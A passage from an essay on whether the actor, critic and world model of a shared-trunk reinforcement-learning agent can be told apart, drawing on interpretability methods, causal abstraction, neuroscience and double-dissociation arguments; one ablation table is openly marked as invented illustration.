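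After 30,000 further steps, the two copies were about equally good at predicting video. The copy trained without rewards matched the real video 3.01 decibels better than repeating the last frame did, and the copy trained with rewards 3.14 decibels better. Giving the copies the wrong actions raised their prediction errors by a factor of 1.67 without reward training and 1.62 with it. Hansen and Wang found no significant difference overall.

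So adding a reward objective needn't disrupt a world model. But the model had already trained on video for 180,000 steps before it began learning to predict rewards, and the result might have been different if it had trained on both objectives from the start. Predicting rewards is also a different task from estimating value or choosing actions. The measurements concern video quality, so they don't show whether learning about rewards changed how the network represents a scene. Features good enough to predict the next frame may already contain most of what a reward head needs.

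### From different needs to two representations

Garcin and colleagues' results show that, at least for PPO on these games, an actor and a critic with separate trunks learn different things. The two roles therefore differ in what information they require, as well as in how engineers use their outputs. This rules out dismissing the distinction on the grounds that choosing actions and estimating value are really the same task.

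A shared trunk doesn't necessarily contain two representations, one for each role. Suppose two trunks both serve the inspector perfectly. The first has one unit for whether the part is good and another for the number of parts left. The second has a single unit, whose activation is twice the number of parts left, minus 1 if the current part is defective. A good part with four left gives 8, a defective part with four left gives 7, and so on down to 1. A suitable head can compute the decision or the value from either trunk.

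The first trunk plausibly contains two representations, and one could identify the unit that represents value. In the second, the same unit carries everything. Yet the exact mutual information between features and value is the same for both trunks, as is the information about actions, levels and the next moment. Mutual information depends only on which situations the features distinguish, and both trunks distinguish the same eight. Measuring it, however precisely, therefore can't show which arrangement a shared trunk has.

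Interference is weak evidence that the functions overlap within the trunk. If training had given each function its own units, with separate weights leading to them, noise in the policy's gradient should do little damage to the critic. Yet training one function can harm the other. This harm could occur early in training, before the functions have separated, or in early layers that both use, even if their features are separate by the end of the trunk. Determining whether they overlap requires examining how a trained trunk arranges its information and what each head uses.

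## Finding the directions in the trunk that each head reads

The directions are easiest to find in the trunk's last layer, because each head's weights show exactly what that head takes from the layer. Suppose this layer has three units, with activations a, b and c, and the agent can move up or down. The policy head gives each move a score, and only the difference between the two scores affects the probabilities. If the score for down minus the score for up is a + c, and the value estimate is a + b, then the policy depends on the direction (1, 0, 1) in activation space and the value on the direction (1, 1, 0).

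If the activations start at 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6, changing them has these effects:

| Change to the activations | Probability of moving down | Value estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 0.6 |
| Add 1 to b | 73% | 1.6 |
| Add 1 to c | 88% | 0.6 |
| Add 1 to a | 88% | 1.6 |
| Add 1 to a, subtract 1 from b and from c | 73% | 0.6 |

A change along (0, 1, 0) affects only the value, a change along (0, 0, 1) affects only the policy, and a change along (1, 0, 0) affects both. A change along (1, −1, −1) affects neither head's output.

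A geometric criterion for telling components apart treats each one as the readout subspace of its head. If the head is linear, this subspace contains every combination of the head's weight vectors, and a change at right angles to all of them leaves the output as it was. The cosine between two readout directions measures how much they overlap. Here it is:

(1 × 1 + 0 × 1 + 1 × 0) / (√2 × √2) = 0.5

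With a cosine of 0, a step along the value's direction moves the value as efficiently as possible and leaves the policy unchanged. With a cosine of 1 or −1, any step that moves the value also moves the policy. At 0.5, a step along the value's direction, (1, 1, 0), moves the policy, but a step along (1, 2, −1) does not. A step of a given length that leaves the policy unchanged can move the value 87% as far as an unrestricted step can.

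This criterion also distinguishes the assembly-line inspector's two trunks, which mutual information could not do. The heads read directions at right angles in the two-unit trunk, but the single-unit trunk has only one direction, so both heads have to read it.

The Procgen agent's policy head turns 256 activations into 15 scores. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so the policy depends on at most 14 directions. The value head reads one, which leaves at least 241 directions that neither head reads.

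A world model can be only partly separable from the critic. If a third head predicted all 256 activations one step later, it might read every direction in the trunk, including those that the policy and value heads read. Any change to the value estimate would then come with a change to the world model's prediction, but many changes to the prediction would leave the policy and the value estimate unchanged.

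### Silent directions in the brain

Neuroscientists had used the same geometry for years to explain how a group of neurons can be active without affecting everything it connects to. In some experiments, a monkey sees a target but must wait for a signal to reach for it. During the wait, neurons in the motor and premotor cortex change their activity depending on the coming reach. These areas connect to the spinal cord, yet the muscles stay still. The standard explanation was that the activity during the wait is a weaker version of the activity during movement, too weak to make the muscles contract.

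In 2014, Matthew Kaufman and colleagues proposed a different explanation. If a muscle responds to the sum of two neurons' activity, one neuron can speed up by as much as the other slows down without changing the muscle's input. Kaufman and colleagues recorded from both areas while monkeys prepared and made straight and curved reaches, and compared the neurons' activity with the muscles'. They found that preparation mostly used combinations of activity that cancel out in this way, which neuroscientists call output-null directions.

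Lebedev (2017) argues in *Cortical activity in the null space* that the finding appears to contradict some earlier results. In *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement*, Darlington and Lisberger (2020) studied a region that helps monkeys follow moving objects with their eyes. Preparatory activity there predicted the movement, which is evidence against the output-null explanation for that region. They suggest that the region's output sets how strongly the eyes respond to visual motion and does not command the movement itself.

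In 2019, João Semedo and colleagues applied a similar idea to communication between brain areas. They recorded simultaneously from two connected visual areas, V1 and V2. Activity varies from trial to trial even when an animal sees the same image, and they asked which of V1's fluctuations predicted V2's. For comparison, they also split the V1 neurons into two groups and predicted one group's fluctuations from the other's.

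Predicting V2 took 2.2 directions of V1 activity on average, while predicting the other V1 neurons took 3.5. V2's own activity varied along more directions than that of the V1 neurons being predicted (5.0 against 3.7), so the difference wasn't because V2 was simpler. Semedo and colleagues called the few directions that predicted V2 a communication subspace. Byron Yu, one of the study's leaders, explains in the Simons Foundation's *Brain Areas May Use “Subspace” Communication to Talk to One Another* (2019) that such a subspace depends on the weights of the connections. It can exist even if every neuron in one area connects to the other, so it isn't a special group of neurons.

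In a brain, though, researchers have to estimate the subspace from correlations. Wu and Pillow (2025), in *Reduced rank regression for neural communication*, warn that the term "communication subspace" is misleading, because a third area could be driving both areas, or the signals could be running the other way. The estimate also depends on the method: for one of Semedo and colleagues' recordings, the standard method worked best with three directions, while a version that guards against overfitting worked best with seven. Interfering with one area and watching the other gives stronger evidence. Javadzadeh and Hofer (2022), in *Dynamic causal communication channels between neocortical areas*, briefly silenced V1 or a higher visual area in mice. Each area affected the other, but which neurons it affected changed within a tenth of a second.

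These difficulties do not arise at the last layer of an artificial agent. The head's weights are stored in a file and stay fixed after training, and signals run only from the trunk to the head.

According to *Preparatory activity and the expansive null-space* (2024), a neuroscience review of work on movement, output-null activity doesn't drive the muscles directly but is essential to the overall computation, and it can later change into a form that does drive them. Nothing like that happens to activity in the 241 unread directions after the last layer of the Procgen agent, because the program computes new activations for every screen. But in MuZero, the dynamics function could take information in the hidden state that doesn't affect the current policy and value outputs, and carry it into the next hidden state in a form that does affect them.

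### Why separation at the last layer is cheap

The Procgen agent's actor and critic will almost certainly pass the geometric test, but so would two untrained heads with random weights. On average, only 14/256, or about 5.5%, of the squared length of a random value direction lies in the subspace spanned by 14 given policy directions. A step that leaves the policy unchanged can therefore typically move the value about 97% as far as an unrestricted step of the same size. The heads would fail the test completely only if the value direction lay exactly within that subspace.

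The cosine also depends on the arbitrary scale of each activation. Suppose an engineer doubles the activation a and halves both heads' weights on it. The agent's outputs stay the same in every situation, but the readout directions become (0.5, 0, 1) and (0.5, 1, 0), and their cosine drops from 0.5 to 0.2.

The comparison is more meaningful if it accounts for how the activations vary in actual play. Suppose the three activations vary independently, with a variance of 9 for a and 1 for each of the others. The value estimate and the policy's score difference both depend heavily on a, so they usually rise and fall together as the agent plays. Their correlation across situations is 0.9, although the cosine between the readout directions is 0.5.

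Wu and Pillow propose an index of how well a readout lines up with the directions in which the trunk's activity varies most. The value estimate in this example has a variance of 9 + 1 = 10. Readouts whose weights have the same Euclidean norm can have variances from 2 to 18, so the index is (10 − 2) / (18 − 2), or 0.5. An index near 0 would mean the head depended on the directions in which the trunk varies least.

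Some directions may hardly vary, such as those of the many Procgen units with outputs close to zero. Increasing such a unit's output can still change the value estimate, but this only shows what the critic would do in a state the agent may never be in.

The most serious limitation is that the last layer contains only the results of the trunk's computation. Two heads could read perpendicular directions in that layer even if every earlier unit contributed to both. Earlier layers have no heads attached, and because the layers in between are nonlinear, the directions in an earlier layer that affect the value can change from one screen to the next. Finding a component in those layers requires starting with a hypothesis about what the trunk computes.

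### Swapping a value in an earlier layer

Causal abstraction is a theory of when such a hypothesis is correct. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use it in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* to say what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. A researcher writes the hypothesis as a simple causal model, a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others, and matches its variables to parts of the system. The model fits if changing a variable in the model has the same effect as making the corresponding change to the system.

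Their example is a circuit that checks whether its first two inputs match, whether its last two match, and whether those two answers agree. They describe a small network that does the same job, but no single unit in it records whether the first two inputs match. One unit's activation is the amount by which the first input exceeds the second, or zero if it doesn't. Another's is the amount by which the second exceeds the first, or zero if it doesn't. The first two inputs match exactly when these activations are equal, so the variable for whether they match corresponds to the pair of units.

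For the assembly-line inspector, a simple model might have one variable for the number of parts left, which determines the value, and another for the quality of the current part, which determines the decision. Suppose a layer in the middle of the trunk has two units. The activation of one is the number of parts left plus the quality (1 for good, 0 for defective), and the activation of the other is the number left minus the quality. To test whether this layer contains the value variable, a researcher can try to transfer it from one situation to another:

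1. Run the network on a good part with four left, called the base, and record the activations, 5 and 3.
2. Run it on a defective part with one left, called the source, and record the activations, 1 and 1.
3. Convert each pair into its sum and difference. The base gives 8 and 2, and the source gives 2 and 0.
4. Replace the base's sum with the source's, which gives 2 and 2.
5. Convert back to activations, which gives 2 and 0.
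6. Put these into the network and run the remaining layers.

The simple model predicts that the inspector will still accept the part but will now estimate a value of 1. The network's output matches this prediction, because half the sum of the new activations (the value) is 1 and half their difference (the quality) is also 1. If the researcher had swapped only the first unit, the activations would have been 1 and 3, giving a value of 2 that neither situation has and a quality of −1 that no part has.

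Steps 3 to 5 convert the activations into new variables, swap one, and convert back. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) calls this a distributed interchange intervention. Researchers repeat it with many pairs of situations and calculate the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps in which the network's output matches the simple model's. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for such methods, uses this accuracy to measure how faithfully the simple model describes the network.

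In a real trunk, nobody knows in advance which conversion to use. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to learn a conversion that makes the swaps have the predicted effects, without changing the network's weights. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains that the search also sets aside a subspace for activity that doesn't affect behaviour, much like the directions that neither head reads.

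A successful swap can still have a misleading explanation. In one of the experiments that introduced the method, the search found a perfect match for a variable that recorded whether one word implies another, but this representation could be broken down into representations of each word's identity. Something similar could easily happen with a critic. If each level of a game has a typical value, a part of the trunk that records the level could pass many tests for a value variable.

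### Matching any network to any algorithm

The results also depend on which conversions the search may use. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if there are no restrictions beyond being reversible, almost any network can be matched to almost any algorithm for the same task. The proof assumes that:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as screens made of pixels can;
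- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer;
- every output is obtainable from some set of activations in every layer;
- the algorithm's steps can be lined up with the network's layers;
- the network performs the task correctly.

These conditions are fairly mild, although the second may fail in a trunk that discards information. The proof relies on activations being different for every input, and so identifying the input completely. This lets a sufficiently complicated conversion work like a lookup table. A swap produces a label such as "number left from the source, everything else from the base". The conversion only has to map this label to a set of activations that makes the later layers output "accept, value 1", and the third assumption guarantees that such a set exists. The match therefore succeeds whether or not the network ever used the number of parts left.

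Sutter and colleagues also showed that gradient descent can find such conversions. They tested language models with 31 million to 410 million weights on completing sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The hypothesized algorithm works out the order of the names and uses it to pick the right one. With a complicated conversion, the swaps matched the algorithm 100% of the time in models with random weights, which can't do the task. In a simpler task with only two possible answers, the accuracy for random networks was over 80%.

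This is a serious problem for anyone looking for a critic. An agent might learn its moves by copying a human player and never estimate value. If its moves agree with those of an algorithm that evaluates every move and takes the best, an unrestricted search could find the algorithm's value variables inside the agent. Someone who thought desires were in the critic could then mistakenly attribute a desire to an agent that has no critic.

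Philosophers have faced a version of this problem for decades. An early view held that a physical system carries out a computation if its states can be paired with the computation's states so that they change in step. By that standard, a rock can run a program, because it goes through a series of different states over an hour, and the first can be paired with the program's first state, the second with its second, and so on. Hilary Putnam developed an argument of this kind, and John Searle suggested that, on this view, the wall behind him was running a word processor.

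David Chalmers replied that the pairing has to hold for more than what actually happened. The system needs parts whose causal relations mirror those of the program, so that it would also have gone through the right states if its input or one of its parts had been different. This rules out the rock, because nothing in it would have changed in the right way if the program had received different input.

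It does not rule out the matches that Sutter and colleagues found, because they pass interchange interventions, which test what would happen if a part were different. In another respect, their theorem is weaker than the argument about rocks, because it assumes that the network already gives the right answers. It therefore trivializes only claims about how the network gets those answers. The experiments with random weights go further by using networks that have not learned the task, but there the conversion has learned to do it instead.

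### How simple a conversion has to be

An obvious reply is to allow only simple conversions, usually linear ones. A linear conversion can mix the units in fixed proportions, as with the sum and difference above, but it can't work as a lookup table. Some evidence supports this approach. In the largest model Sutter and colleagues tested, an eight-layer conversion gave nearly perfect results throughout training, even before the model began to learn the task around step 3,000. Linear conversions came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained, roughly in line with its performance.

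Restricting the search to linear conversions can also miss information, since networks seem to encode some of it nonlinearly. The inspector's single-unit trunk is an extreme example. Its activation is even for good parts and odd for defective ones, and half the activation, rounded up, is the number of parts left. A linear conversion can only rescale that one number, so it could never separate the two variables, although later layers could use both. Sutter and colleagues found the linear results intuitively more convincing but could give no formal reason for preferring them. Linear conversions also sometimes scored higher than the model itself did on the task.

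Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that simple conversions can produce false matches too. They describe a language model that correctly chooses between "is" and "are", and imagine adding a unit that records whether the subject is male or female but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. A linear conversion can combine this unit with the direction that controls the verb. Swapping "man" for "woman" then changes "is" to "are", as if the model used gender to choose the verb.

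The same trick works on a critic. Suppose one unit is at 1 when a game's background is black and at −1 when it is white, but the value estimate depends only on another unit, which is at 0 in both cases. Take the direction halfway between the two units, and replace the white screen's component along it with the black screen's. The white screen's activations change from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), and the value estimate goes up by 1, so the critic appears to value black backgrounds more highly. The search found these parasite features, as the paper calls them, in real models, in tests of grammar and two-digit addition, using linear conversions only slightly more flexible than rotations.

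Swapping all the activations in the layer, instead of just one direction, would expose the error in the background example. The value estimate would stay at 0 because both screens have the same value. A partial swap that has a larger effect than a complete one is therefore suspicious. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023), swapping one misleading direction reduced a language model's preference for the right answer by 46.7%, while swapping the whole layer gave −8% on the same measure. But *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that a direction the earlier paper considered genuine also had a larger effect than the whole layer. The rest of a layer can sometimes counteract a real effect, so a larger effect from a partial swap doesn't prove that the direction is misleading.

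Testing the conversion on new cases is another safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues trained a complicated conversion on sentences with one set of names and tested it on different names, its accuracy was low. Geiger and colleagues also think that the question of which matches to allow is best studied together with generalization. Procgen suits this well, since a researcher could learn a conversion on 200 levels and test it on new ones. This should catch lookup tables, but it wouldn't catch the unit that records the background, because that unit is equally reliable on every level.

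So no single limit on complexity separates real matches from false ones. A claim to have found a value variable in the middle of a trunk is more credible if the conversion is simple, works on new levels, fails on an untrained network and has no more effect than swapping the whole layer. Even then, *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that the model and the network can agree exactly under corresponding changes without this showing where in the network each variable is represented. This is much less of a problem for the readout directions at the last layer, because they come from the agent's own weights and don't require a search for a conversion.

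## Changing one function and leaving the others alone

Changing something in the agent and seeing which of its functions change is a more direct way to look for a component than searching the trunk for a hidden variable. Psychologists had long divided up mental processes this way, often without stating the rule behind it. Sternberg (2003), in *Separate Modifiability and the Search for Processing Modules*, states the rule that two processes are modules if and only if each can change independently of the other. To demonstrate this, an experimenter has to find one factor that changes process A but not B, and another that changes B but not A.

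One of Sternberg's examples is a 1992 experiment by Osman and colleagues. Six people saw a letter or a digit on the left or the right. Its position determined which hand they should respond with, and its type determined whether they should respond. The researchers used electrical activity over the motor cortex to estimate how long people took to select a hand and to decide whether to respond. An awkward pairing of sides and hands added 121 milliseconds to the selection and only about 3 to the decision. Making letters and digits harder to tell apart added 43 milliseconds to the decision and only about 2.5 to the selection.

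The small measured effects matter as much as the large ones. Sternberg warns that failing to find a significant effect is poor evidence that there isn't one, because a small or noisy experiment can easily miss it. The measured effect of 2.5 milliseconds, for example, is compatible with a true effect of up to 15 milliseconds. An experimenter therefore has to decide how small an effect must be to count as none, and then show that the true effect is probably smaller.

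### Two processes or two tasks

Separate modifiability is easy to confuse with a double dissociation of tasks, a common kind of evidence in the study of brain damage. Two tasks doubly dissociate if one patient does badly on the first and well on the second, and another patient does the reverse. Temporary interference with the brain can produce the same pattern. Merabet and colleagues asked people to feel patterns of raised dots and judge either how rough they were or how far apart the dots were. Magnetic stimulation of a brain area involved in touch made the roughness judgements less sensitive but hardly affected the distance judgements. Stimulating the visual area at the back of the brain impaired the distance judgements but hardly affected the roughness judgements.

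Sternberg calls the experiment elegant, but points out that it doesn't show whether either task breaks down into separate processes. Both tasks presumably involve moving the fingers, forming an impression of the dots, picking out the relevant feature and turning it into a number, and they could differ at any of these stages. Similarly, suppose an agent plays two games, and damage to one set of units ruins its play in the first while damage to another set ruins its play in the second. That would be evidence about how the agent stores the games, but not about whether its actor and critic are separate in either one.

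To show that a change affects only one function, one has to measure the policy and the value estimate directly. The agent's score isn't enough, because in an agent that searches ahead it depends on the actor, the critic and the world model together. *How to discover modules in mind and brain* (Henson, 2011) shows that a single process can explain almost any pattern of effects that two factors have on a single measure. Selective effects on two measures are much stronger evidence of two processes, provided that each measure always moves in the same direction as the process behind it.

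### Which parts belong to the critic at all

Before asking whether the critic is separate from the actor, one might want to know which parts of the trunk belong to the critic. In 2007, the philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test for this called mutual manipulability. Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, illustrate the problem with a worm that backs away when something touches its head. Under Craver's test, a neuron belongs to the mechanism for backing away if it is part of the worm, if changing its activity changes how the worm backs away, and if changing how the worm backs away changes the neuron's activity.

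The test counts a unit in the trunk as part of the critic if disabling it changes the value estimate and if it responds when the agent's situation changes in a way that affects value. A unit with no outgoing connections might track value perfectly, but it would fail the first condition because disabling it would change nothing. A constant added to every estimate would fail the second because it is the same in every situation. Craver and colleagues treat meeting both conditions as sufficient for being part of a mechanism, so failing one doesn't prove that something is outside it.

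Critics objected that the test was incoherent. An experimenter can't change how the worm backs away and then watch for an effect on the neuron, they argued, because the neuron's activity is part of the backing away. Craver and colleagues accept that a whole can't cause changes in its own parts. In their revised test, the experimenter sets the process off by touching the worm's head and records what the neuron does. On their account, the neuron is part of the mechanism because it lies on a causal path between the touch and the movement.

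Baumgartner and Casini argue in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* that the revision fails too, and *Rethinking interlevel experiments* argues that it reduces being part of a mechanism to being an intermediate cause. That reduction may be a loss for a general theory of parts and wholes, but it matters less for a neural network, where an engineer would be looking for exactly that, an intermediate cause between the screen and the value estimate.

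Under the mutual manipulability test, a trunk unit that affects both outputs belongs to both the actor and the critic. The test can therefore identify which units belong to each, but finding out how independent the actor and critic are requires comparing the effects on both outputs.

### A protocol for a trained agent

Here is how one could make that comparison in an agent with three heads on one trunk:

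1. Turn off learning and record several thousand situations from the agent's play.
2. Choose a set of units or weights and disable it.
3. Run the damaged network on the recorded situations. Measure how far the action probabilities have moved (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), how much the value estimates have changed, and how much worse the world model's predictions are.
4. Do the same with many random sets of the same size from the same layers.
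5. Look for sets that affect one function much more than the random sets do, and affect the others by less than a limit fixed in advance. Check them on new situations.
6. Report how much of the network these selective sets make up, and which layers they are in.

Comparing the damaged network's estimates with the original network's on the same recorded screens avoids mistaking worse play for damage to the critic. If the damage makes the agent play badly, it will collect less reward, so even an undamaged critic's estimates would be too high.

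The figures in the following table are invented. They describe an agent whose trunk has 1,000 units, with 20 disabled at a time:

| Units disabled (invented figures) | Divergence in policy | Average change in value estimate | Increase in world model's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 0.510 | 0.04 | 2% |
| Set B | 0.002 | 1.30 | 3% |
| Set C | 0.400 | 1.10 | 35% |
| Random sets, average of 100 | 0.010 | 0.10 | 4% |
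| Random sets, largest of 100 | 0.050 | 0.40 | 12% |

Set A is selective for the policy. Its divergence of 0.51 is equivalent to a 50–50 choice between two moves becoming 90–10, while its effects on the other two functions are smaller than those of an average random set. Set B is selective for value, but it also changes the policy slightly, equivalent to a 50–50 choice becoming about 53–47, so whether it passes depends on the limit. Set C is important for all three functions. If the search found 60 units like those in set A and 30 like those in set B, 9% of the trunk would be selective for the actor or the critic.

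The random sets are needed because some sets will look selective by luck. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* presents a network with a single mechanism that shows apparent double dissociations, and attributes them to the tails of a bell curve. Someone who disables enough sets and reports only the two most striking will nearly always have an apparent double dissociation to report.

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) describes "value neurons" in a language model, identified by how heavily a value-predicting probe relies on them. Zeroing the top 20% of these disturbed a second group of reward-related units, in later layers, much more than zeroing a random 20% did. This is good evidence that the two groups are connected, but showing that value can be modified separately would also require showing that the model's word choices stayed much the same.

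Researchers also have to choose how to disable a unit. Setting its activation to zero is simple, but if the activation is normally around 5, zero may put the network in a state it never otherwise reaches. Setting it to its average avoids this but isn't always better. In tests on models trained to score the helpfulness and harmlessness of answers, *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) found that averages gave more variable results than zeros. It seems safest to try both and distrust any set of units that is selective under only one.

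A lack of effect is hard to interpret. *How Do You Act?* (2020) reports that disabling 120 units, 30% of an agent's first layer, didn't affect its performance in one of three control tasks. Those units may have been idle, or other units may have carried the same information. Disabling units in combination can help distinguish these cases, because a unit with a backup affects performance only once the backup is disabled too.

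*Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent* (2019) used something close to this protocol on a simulated rat whose network has "core" units, which mainly represent the task, and "policy" units, which mainly represent movement. Holding policy units at their average activity disturbed the rat's movements more than doing the same to core units. In one case, holding 64 units in the final policy layer this way was enough to disrupt a spinning jump. But the designers had put the core and policy units in different layers, so we can't infer from this what happens inside layers that do both jobs.

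### Prawns, peanuts and shared trunks

Even if the protocol finds two perfectly selective sets, the actor and critic may not be separate systems. Nick Chater explains why in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (2003). Two tasks could share nearly all of one system, with each also needing one tiny part of its own. Damage to either tiny part would ruin the task that needs it and leave the other intact, so the dissociation can be perfectly sharp however small the two parts are.

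Chater's example is digestion. One person is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another is allergic to peanuts but can eat prawns. The same system digests both foods, and the difference between the two people lies in some subtle chemistry, probably late in the process. But if we knew nothing about anatomy, we might conclude that people have one system for digesting prawns and another for peanuts.

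This describes a trunk with two heads almost exactly. In the Procgen agent, deleting the value head destroys the value estimate and has no effect on the policy, and deleting the policy head does the opposite. The double dissociation is complete, yet the two functions share nearly all the network's weights. A double dissociation alone therefore doesn't refute the argument from sharing.

Chater adds that damage can impair one function and spare another even if no part is specialised for either. Practising the javelin and the shot put causes blisters in different places, so one athlete may be unable to throw a javelin and another unable to put the shot, although both events use the whole hand. A trunk unit could likewise matter a lot to the critic and a little to the actor. Disabling it might ruin the value estimate while the actor's preferred move still ranks narrowly first.

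Backups can also produce a dissociation. A healthy person uses their right hand and their legs both to pick fruit and to write on a blackboard. If they injure that hand, they can still pick fruit with the left but can't write on the blackboard. If they injure their legs instead, they can write sitting down but can't pick fruit. In a network, the policy head might be able to get an enemy's position from either of two units, while the value head relies on one of them. Disabling that unit would then harm only the critic, even though the actor had been using it too.

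Dissociations can suggest the wrong parts even in a system that does have parts. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* (Chater and Ganis, 1991) examines a memory circuit of seven logic gates that can either repeat each signal it receives or hold one signal and ignore the rest. Of 30 kinds of damage, 5 abolished only the repeating, 9 abolished only the holding, and 16 abolished both. The circuit has no separate components for repeating and holding, though these results suggest that it does. The nearest thing to a division is between gates that let signals in and gates that store them, and both kinds take part in both tasks.

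Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, found a double dissociation in a neural network trained to get from a word's spelling to its meaning. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract ones, so they could make better use of the network's recurrent connections, which feed activity back to refine an answer. Abstract words depended more on the feed-forward connections from the spelling. Damage to the feed-forward connections impaired performance on abstract words more, while damage to the recurrent ones impaired performance on concrete words more. Neither kind of word had its own module, and both used both sets of connections.

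In *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, Bullinaria thinks the disagreement with Plaut is mostly about terminology. Plaut's network had two sets of connections that did different things, and one could reasonably call them modules, though not modules for concrete and abstract words. Bullinaria reports that in networks where every unit contributes to everything, damage generally produces single dissociations, in which performance always drops more on the same kind of item. The exceptions include very small networks, where one unit can act as a module, and cases where one kind of item is irregular but very common and the other is regular but rare.

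Bullinaria also describes a confound that could easily affect an actor and critic. Two tasks may draw on a single resource but respond differently to losing it. For example, a value estimate might get steadily worse as units are lost, while the policy holds up until another move overtakes the best one, and then collapses. An experimenter who tried only light damage would then find that the critic suffered more, another who tried only heavy damage would find that the actor did, and together they would report a double dissociation. Experimenters can rule this out by varying the amount of damage to a given set of units and checking whether the same function always suffers more.

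### Reporting size and depth

These objections show that we can't infer two separate systems from a double dissociation, but they weaken the case for separate modifiability much less. If someone can change the critic without changing the actor, the two are separately modifiable, however small the changed part is. This doesn't show that they are separate throughout the network, so the last step of the protocol is to report the size of the selective parts and the layers they are in.

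A yes-or-no test for perfectly selective sets would give the same result for two agents with very different structures. In the first agent, the only selective weights might be in the heads, which fits Chater's description of a single system with two tiny special parts. In the second, 5% of the units might be selective halfway through the trunk, 20% a few layers later, and 60% in the last layer, so that the actor and critic start out as one system and gradually separate across the layers.

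Nafi and colleagues' agents did best by one measure when the actor and critic separated after the tenth of fifteen convolutional layers. The protocol could show whether a fully shared trunk divides itself at about that depth.

It also helps to think of separateness as a matter of degree. In 1962 Herbert Simon, whose arguments for modular organization Sternberg cites, described "nearly decomposable" systems, in which interactions within parts are much stronger than interactions between them. Simon imagined a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Temperatures even out quickly between the cubicles in a room but slowly between rooms. One can therefore study each room by itself over a few minutes, but has to consider the whole building over a few days.

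Time scale matters for agents too. An actor and critic with separate networks still affect each other during training, so they are independent only while the agent computes a single move. It would be odd to demand more independence than this from two functions that share a trunk.

Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, use a simple measure of how isolated a group of units is:

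isolation = W_int / (W_int + W_ext)

W_int is the sum of the absolute values of the weights between units in the group, and W_ext is the same sum for the weights connecting the group to the rest of the network. A group with a W_int of 8 and a W_ext of 2 has an isolation of 0.8. The Procgen agent's value output, taken by itself, has an isolation of 0 because all its incoming weights come from the trunk. Yet deleting it produces a perfect dissociation. Isolation and dissociation together describe the agent much better than either does alone.

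### Looking for parts inside shared weights

The protocol requires candidate sets of units, and there are far too many possible sets to try them all. Researchers have developed several ways to search a network's weights for parts.

One of the earlier methods learns which weights a task needs. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, froze a trained network and trained a mask, a list that marks each weight as kept or removed. The training favours masks that remove as many weights as possible while the network still does the chosen task. They could then invert the mask to keep only the weights the task didn't need.

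Csordás and colleagues trained a network to add two separate pairs of numbers. With the mask for the first pair, it got 100% of the first sums right and 1% of the second. With that mask inverted, it got 20% of the first and 94% of the second. The network had apparently learned addition twice, in largely separate weights. In another experiment, a network learned to either add or multiply, using the same inputs and outputs for both. The two operations shared more weights in the first and last layers than in the layers between. The researchers concluded that sharing depends more on whether tasks have the same inputs and outputs than on how similar the tasks are.

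An actor and critic have the same input but different outputs. If the pattern holds for them, they should share more weights in the early layers than in the later ones. A researcher could test this by training one mask to preserve the policy and another to preserve the value estimate. Suppose the policy needs 300,000 weights and the value estimate 100,000, with 80,000 in common. The two then share only 25% of the 320,000 weights that either needs, but 80% of the critic's weights also belong to the actor, so most of the critic would be inside the actor. Csordás and colleagues use both measures because either could mislead alone. Since training a mask is a kind of learning, it would be wise to check that the same procedure fails on an untrained network.

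Soligo and colleagues looked for modules in reinforcement learning agents that moved around small two- and three-dimensional grids to find a goal or a key. During training, the researchers gave each unit a position and penalized connections between distant units, which encouraged clusters to form. A program then identified the clusters as groups of units with strong internal connections and similar activity. Most clusters handled movement along one axis. Disabling one cluster reduced forward and backward moves by 83%, and disabling one in another agent reduced up and down moves by 95%. In an agent trained with a weaker penalty, disabling one cluster reduced up and down moves by 91%, but disabling the other reduced left and right moves by only 42%.

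By the time modules appeared, the penalty had reduced performance by about 12% in two of the environments and by less than 1% in the third. The agents had separate networks for the actor and critic, with the penalty applied only to the actor, so the experiment doesn't test whether a shared trunk divides into an actor and a critic. It does show that an actor can itself have parts, which is interesting if someone wants to find a desire inside one.

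Parameter decomposition aims to find parts in a network without changing how it trains. It splits each layer's weights into many simple pieces that add up to the original, each of which reads one direction in the incoming activations and writes one direction in the outgoing ones. The assembly-line inspector's middle layer had two units, one for the number of parts left plus the quality and one for the number minus the quality. If the layer before it had one unit for each quantity, the weights between the layers would split into one piece that adds the number to both units and another that adds the quality to the first unit and subtracts it from the second. Removing the second piece would leave the value estimate correct, but the inspector would treat every part as defective. The critic and the actor would therefore have separate weights in a layer where they share every unit.

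*Interpretability in Parameter Space*, from 2025, tested an early version of the method on three toy models. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a later version to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. The later version looks for pieces such that any one input needs only a few of them. Removing any combination of the others must leave the output unchanged, even when an adversary picks the most harmful combination. This requirement is close to separate modifiability and much stronger than surviving a few random tests. Bushnaq and colleagues also used the pieces to edit by hand how the model predicts words about emotions.

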